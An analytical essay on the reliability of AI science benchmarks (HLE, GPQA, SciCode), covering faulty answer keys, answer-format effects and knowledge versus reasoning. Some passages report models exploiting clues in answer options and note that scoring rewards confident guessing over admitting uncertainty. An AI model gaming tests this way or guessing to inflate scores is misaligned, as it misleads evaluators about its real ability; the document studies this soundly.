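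HLE's organisers responded with their own review of these subjects, which found about 18% disagreement. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives two reasons why outsiders may reject a correct answer key. Some questions rest on a contributor's own experiments, which a literature search can't confirm. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, but some reviewers looked for support for an open-ended answer instead.

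The second reason is fair. The first is weaker, because if only the contributor can confirm an answer, neither a specialist nor a model can reliably work it out. The dispute has little effect on HLE as a whole. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 450 of its 2,500 questions, and the difference between 18% and 29% of those is about 50 questions, or two percentage points on the total score.

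A much larger audit at Alibaba, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), checked all 2,500 questions, covering every subject. Outside experts reviewed each question, answer and worked solution, several models attempted the question up to eight times, and Alibaba's experts decided whether it could stay as it was. Two outside teams then independently proposed repairs for the fixable questions. In the end, 668 questions passed unchanged, 1,143 passed after revision and 689 remained uncertain.

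The 73% figure overstates how much of HLE is faulty, because many of the revised questions had errors only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect marking. The models' scores on text-only questions give a better estimate. After the revisions, GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 points on the questions whose wording or key had changed. If its performance on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up 9.95/38.04, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for most of the other models.

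| Audit | Part of HLE | Share judged faulty |
|---|---|---|
| HLE's organisers | Sample of the whole test | 15.4% |
| HLE's organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18% |
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | About 29% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only, all subjects | About 26% with a revised question or key |
| Ansari and colleagues | Text-only physics | At least 43% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different subjects and partly because each group used its own standard. Alibaba's experts also corrected notation that may not have misled anyone, whereas HLE's organisers counted only disagreements that remained after discussion with the question's writer. Physics questions may be faulty more often than average, or the Yale-led team may have been stricter about missing assumptions.

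### How a filter for hard questions collects wrong keys

HLE's error rate is high partly because of adversarial filtering, which keeps questions that models are marked as getting wrong. An easy question with a wrong answer key passes this filter because models' correct answers are marked wrong.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answer keys, and the models can solve 80% of the questions in each group. The filter removes questions where the models' answers match the key, so it removes 760 of the 950 sound questions and leaves 190. If the models' answers never match a wrong key, all 50 faulty questions remain. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%, and the models are marked wrong on 40 questions that they answered correctly.

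Human reviewers can catch some faulty questions, but Phan and colleagues asked them to spend only a few minutes checking each one. Offering prizes for questions that models fail also rewards honest mistakes, because if a contributor miscalculates the answer, models that answer correctly will be marked wrong.

The scores in *HLE-Verified* fit this explanation. Grok 4.1, one of the weaker models tested, scored 43% on the questions with revised wording or keys and, by the 26% estimate, only about 24% on the rest. Many of the revised questions were apparently quite easy once they had the right key. The revision process may also have contributed, because models suggested some of the repairs, and the experts who made the final decisions were more likely to consider an answer that several models had given.

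GPT-6 Astra scored about seven points higher on HLE-Diamond, the organisers' refined set, than on HLE with tools, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored five points lower. If wrong answer keys had been the main reason for low scores on the original test, we might have expected large gains on the refined set. But the organisers may have kept harder questions, so this comparison can't show how many of the models' remaining errors are genuine.

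### Faulty tests of scientific programming

SciCode tests models on writing programs for research problems in physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Each problem has several steps, and a model must pass the tests for every step to solve it. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited all 65 test problems, including those that models had solved. They found 263 defects, 192 of which cause the tests to reject correct programs.

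These 192 defects affect 54% of the steps but 91% of the problems, because one faulty step can make a whole problem faulty. For example, if each problem had five steps and 20% of steps were faulty at random, only 33% of the problems (0.8⁵) would have no faulty steps.

Recognising 150 of the 192 required specialist knowledge. In one task, the program had to split a matrix into two factors. Two standard ways of finishing the calculation give results that differ by a sign in the last column, and both are correct, but the test accepted only one. Other tests accepted only the exact numbers produced by one sequence of random draws, so a correct program that drew its random numbers in a different order would fail.

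Hu and colleagues dropped one problem that had no unique answer and corrected the rest. They then tested twelve models on the old and new versions:

| | Original SciCode | SciCode-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Steps passed | 45–60% | 84–98% |
| Whole problems solved | 9–27% | 69–92% |

This audit avoids the main weakness of the HLE-Physics audit because its reviewers also looked for errors that helped the models. They found only eight overly lenient tests, which they tightened. Wrong programs seldom pass a faulty test by accident, just as wrong answers seldom match a faulty exact-match key, so the unchecked keys in HLE-Physics are unlikely to have inflated GPT-5.6-Sol's score by much.

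These scores come from the easier version of SciCode, which gives models an expert-written explanation of the scientific background. Even after the problems were corrected, GPT-5.5 solved only 65.6% of them without this explanation, compared with 90.6% with it.

### Correction can widen the gap between models

Before correction, the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored about as well as GPT-5.6-Sol on three of the four tests below. After correction, it scored lower on all of them.

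| Test | GPT-5.6-Sol's lead before | GPT-5.6-Sol's lead after |
|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 0.3 points | 5.8 points |
| CMT-Benchmark | −0.5 points | 3.1 points |
| CritPt | 8.9 points | 20.8 points |
| SciCode, steps passed | −2.1 points | 9.1 points |

This is roughly what the formula at the start of the section predicts, since faults that affect every model shrink the differences between their scores. On CritPt, Kimi K3 had 73% of GPT-5.6-Sol's score before correction and 76% after it, but the difference in points grew because both scores nearly tripled. GPT-5.6-Sol's corrected lead of 21 points is 2.7 times its standard error by the simple formula, whereas the 3-point lead on CMT-Benchmark could easily be due to chance.

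GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Kimi K3 on HLE-Physics grew for a different reason. Reviewers checked only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in the audit run, so the team could not remove any that it had answered correctly in that run, but could remove questions that Kimi K3 had answered correctly. Removing the 86 questions lowered Kimi K3's average number of correct answers by about ten, compared with four for GPT-5.6-Sol. If the team had instead audited the questions that Kimi K3 failed, Kimi K3 might well have come out ahead.

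The models also worked under different conditions on the expert-written benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi K3 had tools and ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which may suit OpenAI's own model better. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B had no tools. Gemini scored 33 points below GPT-5.6-Sol on the corrected CritPt, and part of that gap may come from its lack of tools.

Correction does not always hurt open-weight models. In the *HLE-Verified* results, DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most of any model, 11.5 points, and Gemini 3 Pro gained the least, 7.8, so the gap between them narrowed from 15.5 points to 11.8. On the corrected SciCode, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 84.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 81.2%, although Fable 5 had led on the original version. That difference means little because it is only two problems out of 64, with one run per model.

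Scores on faulty tests can overstate or understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The best evidence comes from audits that check every question, such as those of CMT-Benchmark and SciCode. On both benchmarks, Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6-Sol before the audit and lower after it.

### Searching for faulty questions with statistics

Expert audits are slow, so researchers have looked for ways to decide which questions to check first. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models to do this. On a sound question, models with high overall scores should do better than models with low ones. If the weak models match the answer key and the strong ones don't, the key may be wrong.

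One way to find faulty questions is to measure the correlation between success on a single question and total score. Suppose four models score 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% overall, and only the first two match the answer key on a certain question. The correlation is −0.91, so the method would flag the question for an expert to check. A negative correlation can also expose faulty marking, such as Stanford AI Lab's example of a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00".

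Truong and colleagues tried the method on nine benchmarks. In the best case, experts confirmed that 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. The calculation takes about a minute for a benchmark of 1,000 questions, and a language model can review the flagged questions first to save the experts more time.

The method assumes that one general ability explains most of the results, so a sound question that needs an unusual skill can look suspicious if the models with that skill are weak elsewhere. It also needs models to give different results. If every model fails a question, there is no correlation to calculate, and the method cannot distinguish a wrong answer key from a very hard problem. This is a serious limitation for a test like HLE, whose organisers selected questions that models failed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, which describes the data behind the method, lists about a dozen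 benchmarks, but not GPQA or HLE.

### What scores near 96% imply about GPQA

GPQA has had less scrutiny than HLE. Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* summarises an unnamed researcher's audit of GPQA and two other benchmarks. It reports that up to 12% of the questions were faulty, that these faults explain why models had stopped improving at 92% to 93% on GPQA Diamond, and that the best models reach about 98% on the cleaned sets.

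The figures need caution, partly because the researcher is anonymous. Models have since scored 96.3% on the original Diamond set, so 93% was not its ceiling. The 12% figure also probably does not apply to Diamond. If 24 of its 198 questions were broken, a solver that answered all the others correctly and matched the answer key on a quarter of the broken ones by luck would score about 91%, below the 96.3% that models have reached.

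Current scores allow a better estimate of Diamond's ceiling than the creators' range of 74% to 100%. If a model scores *s* and matches a share *m* of the wrong keys, the share of wrong keys can be at most

(1 − *s*) / (1 − *m*)

The maximum applies if the model answers every sound question correctly. For a score of 96.3%, it depends on *m* as follows:

| Share of wrong keys the model matches | Largest possible share of wrong keys |
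|---|---|
| None | 3.7% |
| A quarter (blind guessing) | 4.9% |
| Half | 7.4% |
| Three quarters | 14.8% |
| 86% | 26% |

The creators' lower limit can be right only if the model matches about 86% of the wrong keys. It could do that by memorising them, since the questions and answers have been public since 2023, or by predicting the writers' mistakes unusually well. If it did neither, at most about 5% of Diamond's keys are wrong, which agrees with the earlier rough estimate of 3% to 4%. This limit applies only to Diamond, since the full collection probably contains more errors.

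A few wrong answer keys cannot explain the models' lead over experts on GPQA Diamond. GPT-6 Astra answered about 190 of the 198 questions correctly, and the experts behind the 69.7% baseline answered 138. If all eight of the model's misses were due to wrong keys, and the experts were marked wrong on them too, removing those questions would raise the model's score to 100% and the experts' to 72.6%. The lead would grow from 26 points to 27.

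Dropping faulty questions could shrink the gap if the model had memorised their wrong answer keys through contamination. Suppose 20 keys were wrong, the model had memorised all of them, and the experts had matched five by luck. Dropping those questions would leave the model with 170 correct out of 178 (95.5%) and the experts with 133 (74.7%), so the model would still lead by about 21 points.

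## How much does the answer format change the comparison?

Every GPQA question comes with four answer options, while about three quarters of HLE's questions have none. Options raise almost everyone's score. They could also change whether experts or models score higher, if they help one group more than the other.

### What a list of options gives away

A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Options also let a test-taker rule out answers that cannot be right, and someone whose result isn't listed knows something has gone wrong and can try again.

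A question from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, shows how the check works. It asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The gas gains 0.5 × 8.314 × ln 2, or about 2.9 joules per kelvin, but that is not one of the options. A careful student would reread the question, notice the word "total" and remember that the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains, so the answer is 0.

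*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemma 3 calculated 2.9 for this question both with and without the options. Given the list, it picked the nearest number, 3.2, despite the warning. The option 0 is also the only one without a unit, a clue that requires no physics.

On some GPQA questions, solvers can avoid most of the work by eliminating wrong options. In one, the solver must find the Kraus operators of a noisy quantum channel, which are matrices that describe how noise changes a quantum state. An expert validator who had made a mistake on it commented that the solver could have found the answer by checking which options met certain conditions, including completeness, which guarantees that probabilities still add up to 1.

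In a simplified version, every option has the form √*a* I, √*b* X, √*b* Y, √*b* Z, where I is the identity matrix and X, Y and Z are the Pauli matrices. Completeness then requires *a* + 3*b* = 1. An option with *a* = 1 − *p* and *b* = *p*/4 adds up to 1 − *p*/4, so the solver can rule it out. An option with *a* = 1 − 3*p*/4 and the same *b* meets the condition. The solver can check this in seconds without deriving the operators.

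### Correcting a score for guessing

Suppose a test-taker knows the answers to a share *c* of the questions and guesses blindly among *k* options on the rest. The expected score is

*s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*

and solving for *c* gives the correction for guessing:

*c* = (*s* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

With four options, this means subtracting 25 points and dividing by 0.75. (An exam that deducts a third of a mark for each wrong answer arrives at the same number.)

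| Test-taker on GPQA Diamond | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 39% | 19% |
| Experts, probably OpenAI's panel | 69.7% | 60% |
| Best model listed by Artificial Analysis | 96.3% | 95% |

Correcting for guessing divides the difference between two test-takers who had the same number of options by 0.75, so it widens the gap without changing their order. The best model's lead over the experts grows from 27 points to 35, and GPT-4's deficit in 2023 grows from 31 to 41. Guessing adds more to the score of whoever knows less, so the multiple-choice format favored GPT-4 in 2023 and favors the experts now. The standard errors grow by the same factor, so the correction doesn't make any lead more certain.

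Correcting for guessing helps when comparing tests with different numbers of options. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, and 61.8% on SuperGPQA, which has 9.67 on average. The corrected scores are 62% and 57%, so about half of the apparent difference in difficulty comes from SuperGPQA's additional options.

The formula assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly, but people can also guess after eliminating some of the options. Someone who always rules out two of the four options and guesses between the other two scores 50% on average. The formula converts that score to 33% of answers known, although this person could not have produced any of them without seeing the options.

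Misconceptions cause the opposite error. If a test-taker knows 60% of the answers and falls for a tempting wrong option on all the rest, the raw score of 60% is right and the score corrected for guessing, 47%, is too low. Good question writers make wrong options tempting, so both errors probably occur on GPQA.

### Answering without seeing the question

Hiding the question can show how much the answer options reveal. Chandak and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on the options from questions not used in training. The last column below corrects their results for guessing.

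| Benchmark | Chance level | Score from options alone | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |

The missing unit in the entropy question is one kind of clue. Another is length, as in an MMLU-Pro question whose right answer is much longer than the others. MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo to make guessing harder, which lowered the chance level from 25% to 10%. Yet the trained model did slightly better on it than on MMLU, perhaps because machine-written options differ in style from the original ones. Chandak and colleagues suspect the same problem in SuperGPQA. They give no such figure for GPQA itself, but note that it was built with explicit measures against these shortcuts.

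The experiment proves that the clues exist, but not that models use them in an ordinary test. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when shown the options alone. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) also tested models on the options alone, without training them for the task. The best of its 27 models, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above chance across the benchmarks.

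Suppose DeepSeek-R1 used the clues as well as the trained model did on every SuperGPQA question it couldn't otherwise answer. Its score of 61.8% would then mean it could answer only (61.8 − 34)/(100 − 34), or 42%, of the questions without help from the options, instead of 57%. The true share is probably higher than 42%, since nobody is known to have trained R1 on lists of options.

### Taking the options away

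A more direct test is to ask the same questions without the answer options. Many GPQA questions don't work this way, because the solver needs the options to know what kind of answer the writer wants, or because several different answers would be correct. Two researchers on Chandak's team went through all 198 Diamond questions and kept 126 that were specific enough and had a single answer.

On those 126 questions, models scored more than 20 points lower without options, and the best reached 60%. Blind guessing explains only part of the drop. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest should score 70% with four options, but the best model must have scored above 80%. The other ten or more points must come from elimination, checking, clues in the options, or correct free-form answers that lost marks.

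Raman and colleagues found even larger effects on a set of 15 benchmarks that includes GPQA Diamond, although they give no separate figure for it. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the answer options. OpenAI's o3 must have gained less, because it scored 77% without the options and could gain at most 23 points.

Part of that gap comes from strict marking. Raman and colleagues marked free answers with a program that penalizes extra digits. If the correct answer is listed as 2.9 and the model answers 2.88, the program marks it wrong, whereas a model that can see the options would choose 2.9.

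Marking explains only part of the difference between formats. Raman and colleagues also had models work out an answer before seeing the options, then pick a letter immediately. Under these conditions, multiple-choice scores were a good guide to free-answer performance. The large gains from multiple choice appeared when models could reason after seeing the options. Picking the option nearest to a wrong result, as Gemma did, explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

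*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) used more flexible marking and found a smaller gap between the two formats. It compared 850 pairs of answers to questions about one day's news. Three language models independently marked the free answers, and all three agreed on 94.7% of them. The chatbots scored 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without. The weakest, GPT-4o mini, lost 22 points without options, while Grok 4 lost 13 and Gemini 3 Pro lost 11.

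The two studies differ on which models benefit most. In the news study, the weakest models gained most, as the guessing formula predicts, because a model that knows less has to guess on more questions. Raman and colleagues found the largest gains among the largest models. News questions mostly test whether a chatbot can find a fact, so they may leave less room for working backwards from the options than mathematics and science questions do.

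### Does the format change the ranking of models?

The chatbots in the news study ranked in the same order in both formats, but Chandak and colleagues found that several models changed rank on GPQA Diamond. Some small closed models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, ranked higher without answer options, while the open-weight models WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout ranked lower. Some developers of open-weight models may have tuned them more closely to multiple-choice tests, or the closed models may have had more training in answering users' questions.

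EPRI (2026), a research institute for the electricity industry, reports that open-weight models score about 81% on its multiple-choice questions, close to the leading models' 83% to 86%. Accuracy on its open-ended questions is about 27 points lower, and top models score 46% to 71% on the expert-level ones. A small gap between open-weight and closed models on a multiple-choice test such as GPQA may therefore be larger without answer options, but testing this would require results for both groups in both formats.

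### "None of the above" and judging every option

Test makers can also keep the answer options but make them less helpful. Raman and colleagues replaced one option in every question with "No other option is correct". On four-option questions, this was the right answer a quarter of the time. Most reasoning models then scored 2 to 15 points lower, even though they had worked on the question before seeing the options.

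Models' mistakes show how much they rely on the right answer being among the options. When it was missing, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 noticed 58% of the time and otherwise chose a wrong option. When the right answer was listed, the model recognised that it was there 94% of the time.

In a stricter format, the test-taker judges each option separately and gets credit only if every judgement is right. Elimination no longer helps, because ruling out one option gives no information about the next. The Virology Capabilities Test uses this kind of format, which may partly explain why virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own areas. If a virologist judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. Such a score is compatible with fairly good knowledge of the subject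 and is not directly comparable to GPQA's 69.7%.

### HLE's two kinds of question

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that models scored higher on HLE's multiple-choice questions than on its exact-match questions. Guessing is one likely reason, but the selection rules were also more lenient for multiple-choice questions. The two formats were tested on different questions, so the gap in scores does not isolate the effect of format.

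Because 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, the total scores put limits on what guessing could have contributed:

- **o1, 8.0%.** If it got 20% of the multiple-choice questions right, as a blind guesser would with five options, they contributed 4.8 points. Its accuracy on exact-match questions would then have been only about 4%.
- **GPT-4o, 2.7%.** Even if every one of its correct answers was on a multiple-choice question, it got at most 11% of those right. With five options, that is worse than guessing.
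- **Claude Fable 5.1, 65.0% with tools.** Even with a perfect score on the multiple-choice questions, it must have answered at least 54% of the exact-match questions correctly.

GPT-4o's strange-looking result follows from the filter, which kept multiple-choice questions on which the chosen models did worse than chance. The models tended to choose wrong options on these questions, so correcting for guessing would be misleading here. Guessing may account for more than half of o1's score, but it can account for very little of current models' scores on HLE.

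The incentive to guess would remain even without answer options. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that HLE, like most tests, gives no credit for answering "I don't know". Neither format deducts points for a wrong answer, so a model will score at least as high by always answering as by sometimes saying it doesn't know.

### Do options help experts as much as models?

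None of these experiments tested experts. The nearest thing to a human comparison comes from two sets of questions about faulty laboratory protocols. ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, offers options, while BioLP-bench asks the test-taker to identify the mistake without any. Experts and an early version of o1 took both:

| | ProtocolQA, with options | BioLP-bench, without options |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 79% | 38% |
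| o1-preview | 81% | 36% |

Both scores fell by more than half, and the model lost only four points more than the experts. This suggests that people depend on answer options about as much as models do. But the two tests contain different questions, and BioLP-bench may be harder for other reasons. The LAB-Bench experts were also PhD-level scientists, while the BioLP-bench experts were graduate students because its creator could not afford more senior ones. The experts' scores might have fallen less if both groups had been equally senior.

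Multiple-choice questions could favor either experts or models. Checking four options is often quicker than deriving an answer, which would help an expert with limited time more than a model that can quickly write out pages of working. But a model may have seen millions of multiple-choice questions in training and learned patterns that a chemist taking one test would not.

In a proper experiment, two experts could answer each of the 126 suitable Diamond questions with the options, and two others could answer it without them. At GPQA's rate of about $100 an hour and half an hour per question, the 504 answers would cost only about $25,000. That many answers would be enough to detect a drop as large as the models' 20 points.

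Until someone runs that test, the size of the current lead gives some guidance. The best model is 27 points ahead of the experts on GPQA Diamond. The format could explain that whole lead only if removing the options lowered the model's score by 27 points more than the experts'. The experts would lose about ten points even if the options had only helped them guess, so the model would have to lose about 37 and fall below 60%.

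Some models in the study by Raman and colleagues did lose that much, but they were 2025 models and the marking was stricter. The strongest chatbots in the news study lost 11 to 13 points. Current models can also do well on hard science questions without answer options. For example, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 87.5% on the corrected CritPt challenges. The answer format is therefore unlikely to account for the whole lead.

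The answer format matters much more for the earliest claims. When o1 overtook the experts in 2024, its lead was less than eight points. If the multiple-choice options helped o1 slightly more than they helped the experts, the experts could have scored higher than o1 on free-response questions.

### The case for keeping multiple choice

Frederick J. Kelly introduced multiple-choice questions in 1916 as a quick and objective alternative to marking essays, and later warned that they reduced learning to finding shortcuts. His original argument still applies, because anyone can mark a letter, two markers will never disagree about it, and the result doesn't depend on which language model marks it.

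Free-text answers are much harder to mark. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) reports that exact matching failed on short answers because "O(n)" and "linear time" mean the same thing. Searching each response for the correct answer did not work well either, so the researchers marked half of the responses by hand.

Medical answers vary even more. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), which tests how well language models mark such answers, physicians judged up to 66% of a model's answers correct. Yet for 80% of the 3,800 reference answers, no tested model reproduced the exact wording. Keeping only questions that a simple program can mark would also have made the test easier, because exact matches were almost three times as common among the easiest questions as among the hardest.

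A second language model can do better at marking if it is given the answer key. Chandak and colleagues call this answer matching, and HLE uses it too. HLE's marking model, o3-mini, is instructed only to decide whether the answer and the key agree, not to solve the problem. In one example, it used a half-angle identity to show that two different-looking trigonometric formulas were equal.

To find out how reliable this is, Chandak and colleagues had people mark 792 free answers to GPQA Diamond questions against the key. They then measured each method's agreement with the human marks using Scott's π:

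π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the share of answers on which two markers agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The formula has the same structure as the correction for guessing, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Recent models given the answer key agreed with the human markers about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Models that judged answers without the key did worse, mostly because they accepted wrong answers.

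The human markers were not specialists in every field and only compared answers with the key, so the result shows that models can match answers to the key, not that the keys are right. The researchers also did not test whether the marker would wrongly accept a vague answer or a list of possible answers. Their instructions allow an answer to include more than the key does, which could lead the marker to accept such a list.

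Testing models with free answers was about as expensive as multiple choice, or cheaper, even with marking included, which weakens the cost argument for multiple choice. Models wrote longer responses when they saw options, often because they solved the problem first and then started again when their result wasn't listed.

The stronger objection to dropping the options is that many good questions need them. GPQA Diamond would lose more than a third of its questions, and some HLE questions require choosing the most plausible of several listed explanations. For questions that work in both formats, test makers could ask for a free answer first and then reveal the options. This would produce two scores from one sitting, and it would work equally well for human experts and models.

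## Do the models' errors show weak reasoning?

Weak reasoning is one possible cause of a model's genuine errors. A missing fact or a one-off slip would lower the total score by the same amount, so that score can't be used to distinguish these causes. Comparing results across subjects, models and repeated attempts can help.

### What changed when OpenAI trained a model to reason

The best evidence that earlier models had a real weakness in reasoning comes from 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, to teach o1 to write out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 learned to split hard steps into easier ones, notice its mistakes and switch to another approach when one failed. The table compares o1's single-attempt accuracy on GPQA Diamond with that of GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training. The question counts come from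 *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026).

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 points | 82% |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 points | 41% |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 points | 20% |

Many results in physics follow from a few general laws, so someone who knows the laws can often derive the answer by working carefully. In organic chemistry, the product of a reaction may depend on how one reagent behaves, and a solver who doesn't know that behavior may be unable to work out the answer. We would expect the unequal gains if GPT-4o knew most of the physics it needed but could not complete a long derivation.

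*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found a similar pattern in other reasoning models, which benefited greatly from step-by-step solutions in physics but still lagged in chemistry and biology. All of them wrote more on the chemistry problems than on the others, which the paper interprets as a sign that they had trouble finding good solutions.

The biology result is too uncertain to support any conclusion. With 19 questions, a gain of 7.6 percentage points amounts to less than one and a half questions. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each question, GPT-4o got 12 biology questions right, o1 got 13, and o1-preview, the early version of o1, got 14.

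These majority votes also show that random slips were not GPT-4o's main problem. Voting cancels out slips that happen on only some attempts, but it raised GPT-4o's physics score only from 59.5% to 68.6% and its chemistry score from 40.2% to 43.0%. In physics, GPT-4o's majority vote over 64 attempts scored 24 points lower than a single attempt by o1.

OpenAI's table does not isolate the effect of reasoning, though. The company ran o1 with the maximum time to think, and its announcement does not describe either model's training data. If o1 had also been trained on more science, some of the gain would come from knowledge. The table also has no subject scores for OpenAI's panel of PhDs, so it doesn't show whether chemists would have scored above or below o1's 64.7% in chemistry.

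The weakness in chemistry has since largely disappeared. GPT-6 Astra missed about eight Diamond questions in total. Even if all eight were in chemistry, it would have answered 85 of the 93 chemistry questions correctly, or 91%.

### Does GPQA mainly test recall?

A post on the blog From the New World argues that GPQA tests highly specific expertise rather than reasoning, because its creators wanted questions that clever people from other fields could not answer. If so, neither the models' old deficit nor their current lead is strong evidence of how well they reason.

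The argument shows that specialised knowledge is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. GPQA's non-experts could look up facts on the web and still scored only 34%, while experts with the right training missed about a third of the questions. One reader of the post, who has a doctorate in organic chemistry, suspected that most organic chemists would have to write out every variant of the molecules to answer a question whose answer was 16, and might still fail.

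The physics scores also suggest that models do more than recall facts, since long derivations should not help so much on a test of memorised facts. But thinking at length also helps models remember, which weakens this evidence. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that frontier models could recall 10% to 20% of facts only by thinking first, even for questions as simple as where the band Oasis played its first show. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking improved recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones.

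*Thinking to Recall* (2026) proposes two reasons for this effect. Writing more text gives the model more computation before it answers, whatever the text says. Mentioning related facts also makes the right fact easier to retrieve, much as naming a person's colleagues might help someone remember the person's name.

### Supplying the missing facts

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, tried to separate knowledge from reasoning by giving models the facts. They extracted general facts from the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for each question, leaving out the answer and any details of the question. Then they gave two much smaller models each question along with these facts. They also trained copies of both models on worked solutions to mathematics problems, which taught them to reason at length without teaching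 them any science.

| Model | GPQA score without R1's facts | GPQA score with R1's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after mathematics training | 39.5% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after mathematics training | 36.2% | 53.8% |

The facts added 12 to 18 points and the mathematics training added 4 to 10, so lack of knowledge was the larger obstacle for these models. With both kinds of help, they still missed nearly half of the questions. The experiment probably overstates the role of knowledge, because R1 had already chosen the relevant facts, which is part of solving a problem. The two models are also very small by current standards.

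The mathematics training seems to have improved recall as well. When Li and colleagues asked directly about facts the trained Qwen model had used, the trained and untrained versions did about equally well (73% and 72%). But the trained version brought up more useful facts while solving problems. When the researchers gave those facts to the untrained version, its score on a selection of MMLU-Pro questions rose from 59.0% to 63.7%.

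Li and colleagues also looked for questions on which reasoning was the main obstacle. From 15,567 questions in ten science benchmarks, they kept the 1,260 that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong after thinking briefly but right after thinking for longer. Random variation between attempts must account for some of these. But GPT-5, which was not used in the selection, gained 12 points from longer thinking on this subset, compared with 3 on the whole collection. Human reviewers who checked a sample of wrong answers attributed 90% of them to insufficient reasoning.

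### A stronger claim about knowledge

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) wrote 144 pairs of problems for *IsoSci*. The problems in each pair require the same steps but different facts. In one pair, the first problem requires the ideal gas law to calculate a pressure, and the second requires the weak-acid formula to calculate a pH. They gave the pairs to five reasoning models and a standard counterpart of each. In two of the five comparisons, the counterpart was the same model with its reasoning mode switched off.

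Better reasoning should help with both problems in a pair, since both require the same steps. Across the five comparisons, the reasoning version solved at least one problem that its counterpart had missed in 69 pairs, but in 63 of those pairs it gained on only one of the two problems. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that 91% of the gains depended on knowledge.

Chance alone could produce a figure that high. The five comparisons covered 1,440 problems and produced 75 gains, a rate of about 5%, and those gains fell in 69 pairs. If gains that rare occurred at random, about 97% of the pairs with any gain would have only one. The actual share was lower, so gains occurred together slightly more often than chance predicts, which is weak evidence that some came from better reasoning.

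The same study found that o3-mini beat the standard model GPT-4o-mini by 19 points on GPQA Diamond but lost to it by 25 points on the IsoSci problems, which need only three to five steps. The reversal could mean that reasoning models are worse at simple formula problems, but about 23% of all requests in the study returned no valid response, and a limit on output length may have cut off responses from models that write long chains of thought.

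Models can also have the right knowledge and use it badly. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) classified the first mistake in each failed attempt at a set of data-analysis tasks. In physics, models often retrieved the correct equation but matched it to the wrong variables or units. That is a reasoning failure by most definitions, although some of the models tested were small and old.

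*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that many benchmarks require both knowledge and reasoning, and GPQA is clearly one of them. A lead on GPQA therefore does not prove superior reasoning, as the blog post says, but it is wrong to treat the test as pure recall, especially in physics.

### Could the models have memorised the answers?

Contamination would hide weak reasoning, because a model that has memorised the answer doesn't need to work it out. One way to check for contamination is to rewrite the questions and see whether scores fall.

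*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated this for mathematics problems. A language model turns each problem into a template, plus one program that picks new values and another that calculates the new answer. Gemini 3 Pro solved a problem about colouring the corners of an octagon but failed when the octagon became a 12-sided shape. The original involves cases with up to four purple corners, while the new version involves up to six, and the model went wrong at five.

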